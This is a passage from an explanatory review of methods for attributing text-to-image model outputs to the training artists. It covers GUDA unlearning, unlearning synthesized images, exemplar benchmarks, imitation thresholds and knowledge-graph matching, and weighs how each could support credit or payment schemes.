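One way to divide the 6.0 is to average over the order of removal. A's images account for 0.8 if they are removed first and 5.4 if they are removed after B's, so A's average is 3.1. B's is 2.9. The Shapley value, from game theory, extends this average to any number of contributors by including every possible order of removal. Computing it requires a model for every combination of artists: 8 models for three artists and more than a million for twenty.

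### Approximating the retrained models

Even leaving out one artist at a time requires a new training run for each artist. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) approximated each run by fine-tuning the finished model to unlearn one style. They used a lower bound on the log probability of the picture as $\phi$, computed from the denoiser's predictions at many noise levels.

A model that had never seen a style would probably answer a prompt for it with some other style it knows. GUDA trains the model to do this. It takes a training picture in the unwanted style and rewrites the prompt so that the subject stays but the style changes. For example, the words "dynamic forms, energetic" might become "grayscale, sketchy, soft shading". With $x_t$ as the picture plus noise, $c_f$ as the original prompt and $c_a$ as the rewritten one, fine-tuning minimises

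$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_f) - \epsilon_{\text{full}}(x_t, c_a)\|^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise predicted by the model being changed and $\epsilon_{\text{full}}$ is the original model's prediction. A second term keeps the predictions for all other styles close to the original ones.

Murata and colleagues tested this on UnlearnCanvas, a collection of 60 styles with 400 images each. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all 60 styles, then repeated the fine-tuning 16 times, leaving out a different style each time. They used these 16 models to determine the correct answer for each of 320 generated pictures, which was the style whose absence lowered the picture's score most. The prompts described the styles without naming them.

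| Method | Right style ranked first | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 45.6% | 8 h 54 min |
| Average similarity to each style's images | 33.8% | Under 1 min |
| Unlearning the generated picture | 4.7% | 158 h 33 min |
| Retraining without each style | The standard | 46 h 8 min |

Choosing a style at random would be right 6.25 per cent of the time. GUDA clearly beats CLIP similarity search, but it still ranks the wrong style first more than half the time. Its ranking of all 16 styles had a correlation of only 0.239 with the standard. Some of the disagreement may come from the standard, because it used only one retrained model for each missing style. Repeating the retraining would show how often two runs agree on the most important style.

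Murata and colleagues compared GUDA with gradient methods only on CIFAR-10, where the groups are ten classes of small photographs. GUDA ranked the right class first for 72.7 per cent of pictures, compared with 71.6 per cent for DAS, the best gradient method, and 11.8 per cent for TRAK, which is near chance. The difference between GUDA and DAS is too small to show which is more accurate, but GUDA took 2 hours and DAS took 35. GUDA was about 100 times faster than retraining on CIFAR-10 but only about 5 times faster on styles.

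All the models in the style test were fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose original training on billions of web images already included a great deal of art. The model retrained without Cubism, one of the 16 styles, was not fine-tuned on the 400 Cubism images from UnlearnCanvas, but it kept whatever it had learned about Cubism from the original training. The scores therefore measure what the fine-tuning images added. Measuring the influence of an artist's work in the original training data would require repeating that training without her work.

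The groups in UnlearnCanvas are also tidier than collections of real artists' work. Each style has the same number of images and covers the same 20 subjects. A web collection will contain many pictures by some artists and few by others, and some will have the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, moving 5 per cent of each class's images into other classes lowered GUDA's accuracy from 72.7 to 67.3 per cent.

### Unlearning the generated picture

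The method that did so badly on styles comes from Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*. It ranks single training images. Unlearning each training image in turn would take far too long, so the method unlearns the generated picture $\hat{z}$ once and checks which training images the model now predicts worse. The score of a training image $z$ is the rise in its loss:

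$$\tau(z) = L(z, \theta_{-\hat{z}}) - L(z, \theta)$$

If the change to the weights is small enough, unlearning the generated picture ranks the training images in nearly the same order as an influence function. The unlearning has to protect the model's other knowledge, because raising the loss on the picture without that protection produced rankings no better than chance.

To test the rankings, Wang and colleagues removed the top-ranked images, retrained the model from scratch and measured how much its loss on the generated picture rose. They repeated this for 110 pictures from a model trained on MSCOCO, a set of about 118,000 captioned photographs. The table gives the rises in thousandths. It also includes a faster method, which Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) tested in the same way in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*.

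| Images removed | Time per picture | Rise, 500 removed | Rise, 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Most similar, by the image network DINO | 11.6 ms | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Top-ranked by D-TRAK, a gradient method | 46.7 s | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Top-ranked by unlearning (2024) | 2.28 h | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Top-ranked by unlearning with EK-FAC | 2.28 h | 5.8 | 10.7 |
| Top-ranked by the fast method (2025) | 18.7 ms | 5.3 | 9.4 |

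Removing random images raises the loss by 3.5, so only an increase beyond 3.5 is evidence that a method found influential images. By that measure, unlearning and D-TRAK are about equally good, and similarity search achieves more than half of their effect when 500 images are removed.

The fast method learns to imitate the slow one, unlearning with EK-FAC. The researchers used the slow method to rank training images for about 5,000 generated pictures, then trained a network to give each image a vector, so that the cosine between two vectors predicts the rank. The fast method keeps about three quarters of the slow method's excess when 500 images are removed. But it learns only the order of the images, so it can't show how much more the first image mattered than the second.

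Retraining Stable Diffusion would have taken too much computation, so the researchers checked only whether the fast method reproduced the slow method's rankings. The fast method did this well only when it used the captions, whereas on MSCOCO the pictures mattered more. An artist whose pictures have uninformative captions might therefore be ranked too low for her actual influence.

Neither study's retraining test involved artistic styles, and both methods score images one at a time. Such scores can miss interactions within a group, a limitation acknowledged in the 2024 paper. In the GUDA comparison, Murata and colleagues scored only 20 of each style's 400 images to save time, then added up the results. This may have made the method look worse than it is.

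### Tests with known exemplars

Nobody knows which training images shaped an ordinary Stable Diffusion picture. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) therefore created pictures with a known influence. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on one or a few chosen images, called exemplars, and generated new pictures with the result. A good attribution method should rank the exemplars above random images from the original training data. The benchmark has more than 18,000 fine-tuned models and 4 million pictures. Over 11,000 of the models learned a style, from an average of about seven images each.

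In the 2024 study, unlearning the generated picture worked much better than similarity search on 10 of these style models, even though the researchers had trained the similarity networks for this task. The networks sometimes failed to distinguish images that shared the picture's subject from images that shared its style. The two approaches performed about equally on 10 models of single objects.

The known answers are incomplete, as the benchmark's creators acknowledge, because the original training data also shapes the pictures. Some style models learned from paintings by famous artists such as Cézanne, whose work Stable Diffusion was probably already trained on. A method that ranks a painting from that original data first may be right, but the benchmark counts it as an error. Fine-tuning on seven images also gives each one far more influence than one picture among 400, which probably helps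 explain why the same method succeeds here and fails on UnlearnCanvas.

Researchers still use the benchmark. *Unsupervised Synthetic Image Attribution* (2026) hides the exemplars among a million other images.

### How many images a model needs

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated the imitation threshold, the smallest number of training images from which a model can imitate an artist's style or a person's face. They put it at 200 to 600 images for three versions of Stable Diffusion, depending on the version and on whether it was imitating a style or a face.

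The direct experiment would be to train a series of models with different numbers of an artist's images, at an estimated cost of 10 million dollars for a single artist with 100,000 images. Verma and colleagues instead compared different artists within one finished model. They searched the captions for each artist's name and used a style descriptor to discard images that did not show the artist's work. Across styles and faces together, only about 60 per cent of images whose caption gave a name showed that person or that artist's work. They then generated 1,000 pictures for each name, scored their similarity to the training images, sorted the names by image count and looked for the count at which the scores jumped.

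This treats artists as interchangeable, assuming that a model trained on 300 Van Gogh images would imitate him as well as it now imitates another artist with 300 images. The researchers tested that assumption and found that it held. They also assume that no other factor links image counts with imitation, which is harder to accept. A text encoder is likely to represent the names of widely reproduced artists well, and Stable Diffusion's text encoders were trained separately. Some of the jump could therefore come from the encoder recognising the name.

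A low count also doesn't rule out imitation. If artist A has only 100 images in the training data but artist B has 1,000, the model could learn their shared style mostly from B. The threshold also applies only to the original training, since the exemplar models learned styles from about seven images by fine-tuning.

### Matching features without testing influence

All these methods need the training data. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for closed models that compares descriptions of images. A vision-language model describes each image as a set of triples, such as one that links the image to the value "watercolour" by the relation "has texture". A fixed list of relations keeps the descriptions comparable.

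The researchers applied the method to pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. They described frames from ten Ghibli films, then compared photographs with their Ghibli-style versions to find the triples that the restyling had added. Of the 1,519 added triples, all but 40 (2.63 per cent) had a match in the films. Each film accounted for between 9.1 and 11.0 per cent of the matches.

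Aivalis and colleagues take the even spread as a sign that the model absorbed the studio's style broadly. But ten films would also get about 10 per cent each if the triples described features common to most animation. The 1,479 matched triples produced about 104,000 matches, roughly 70 each, which suggests that many of the triples are very general. The study reports no comparison with films from other studios, so it doesn't show that the features are specific to Ghibli. Even a specific match would show only resemblance, because the method doesn't test what the model would generate if it hadn't been trained on the films.

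The paper includes a retraining test on a small model trained on fashion photographs. Removing the images that shared the most features with an output changed the model about as much as removing those picked by an embedding search. Without a comparison with removing random images, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from choosing the right ones.

### Claims for credit or payment

Since copyright doesn't typically protect a style itself, this evidence may matter most for crediting artists voluntarily or for paying them through a scheme that a developer agrees to run.

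| Evidence | Claim it could support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the artist's images | The model would explain this picture less well without her work | Similar artists hide each other's contribution |
| GUDA | The same claim, at lower cost | It often ranks the wrong style first |
| Fast ranking of single images | These pictures are candidates for credit | It gives an order, not amounts |
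| Imitation threshold | The model had enough of her images to learn her style | It gives no evidence about a particular picture |
| Knowledge graph | The picture shares these features with her work | The model may never have seen her work |

In the three-artist example, paying by the effect of leaving out one artist at a time would give C the most. Paying by the Shapley value would give A and B more, but computing it requires training far too many models. A compromise that needs fewer models is to treat artists with similar styles as one group, measure the group's effect and divide the payment within it by an agreed rule.

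Random errors partly cancel out when a scheme pays for thousands of pictures at once, so they matter less, but a bias against artists with close imitators would remain.

The time GUDA needs also grows with the number of artists. On the hardware used in the test, unlearning one style took about 27 minutes and scoring a picture against it took about a second. At those speeds, unlearning the styles of 10,000 artists would take about 190 days, and scoring each picture against all of them would take nearly three hours. A developer could use the fast ranking to pick a few dozen likely artists for each picture and run GUDA's comparison only on those. This would save most of the scoring time, but the developer would still have to unlearn every style beforehand.
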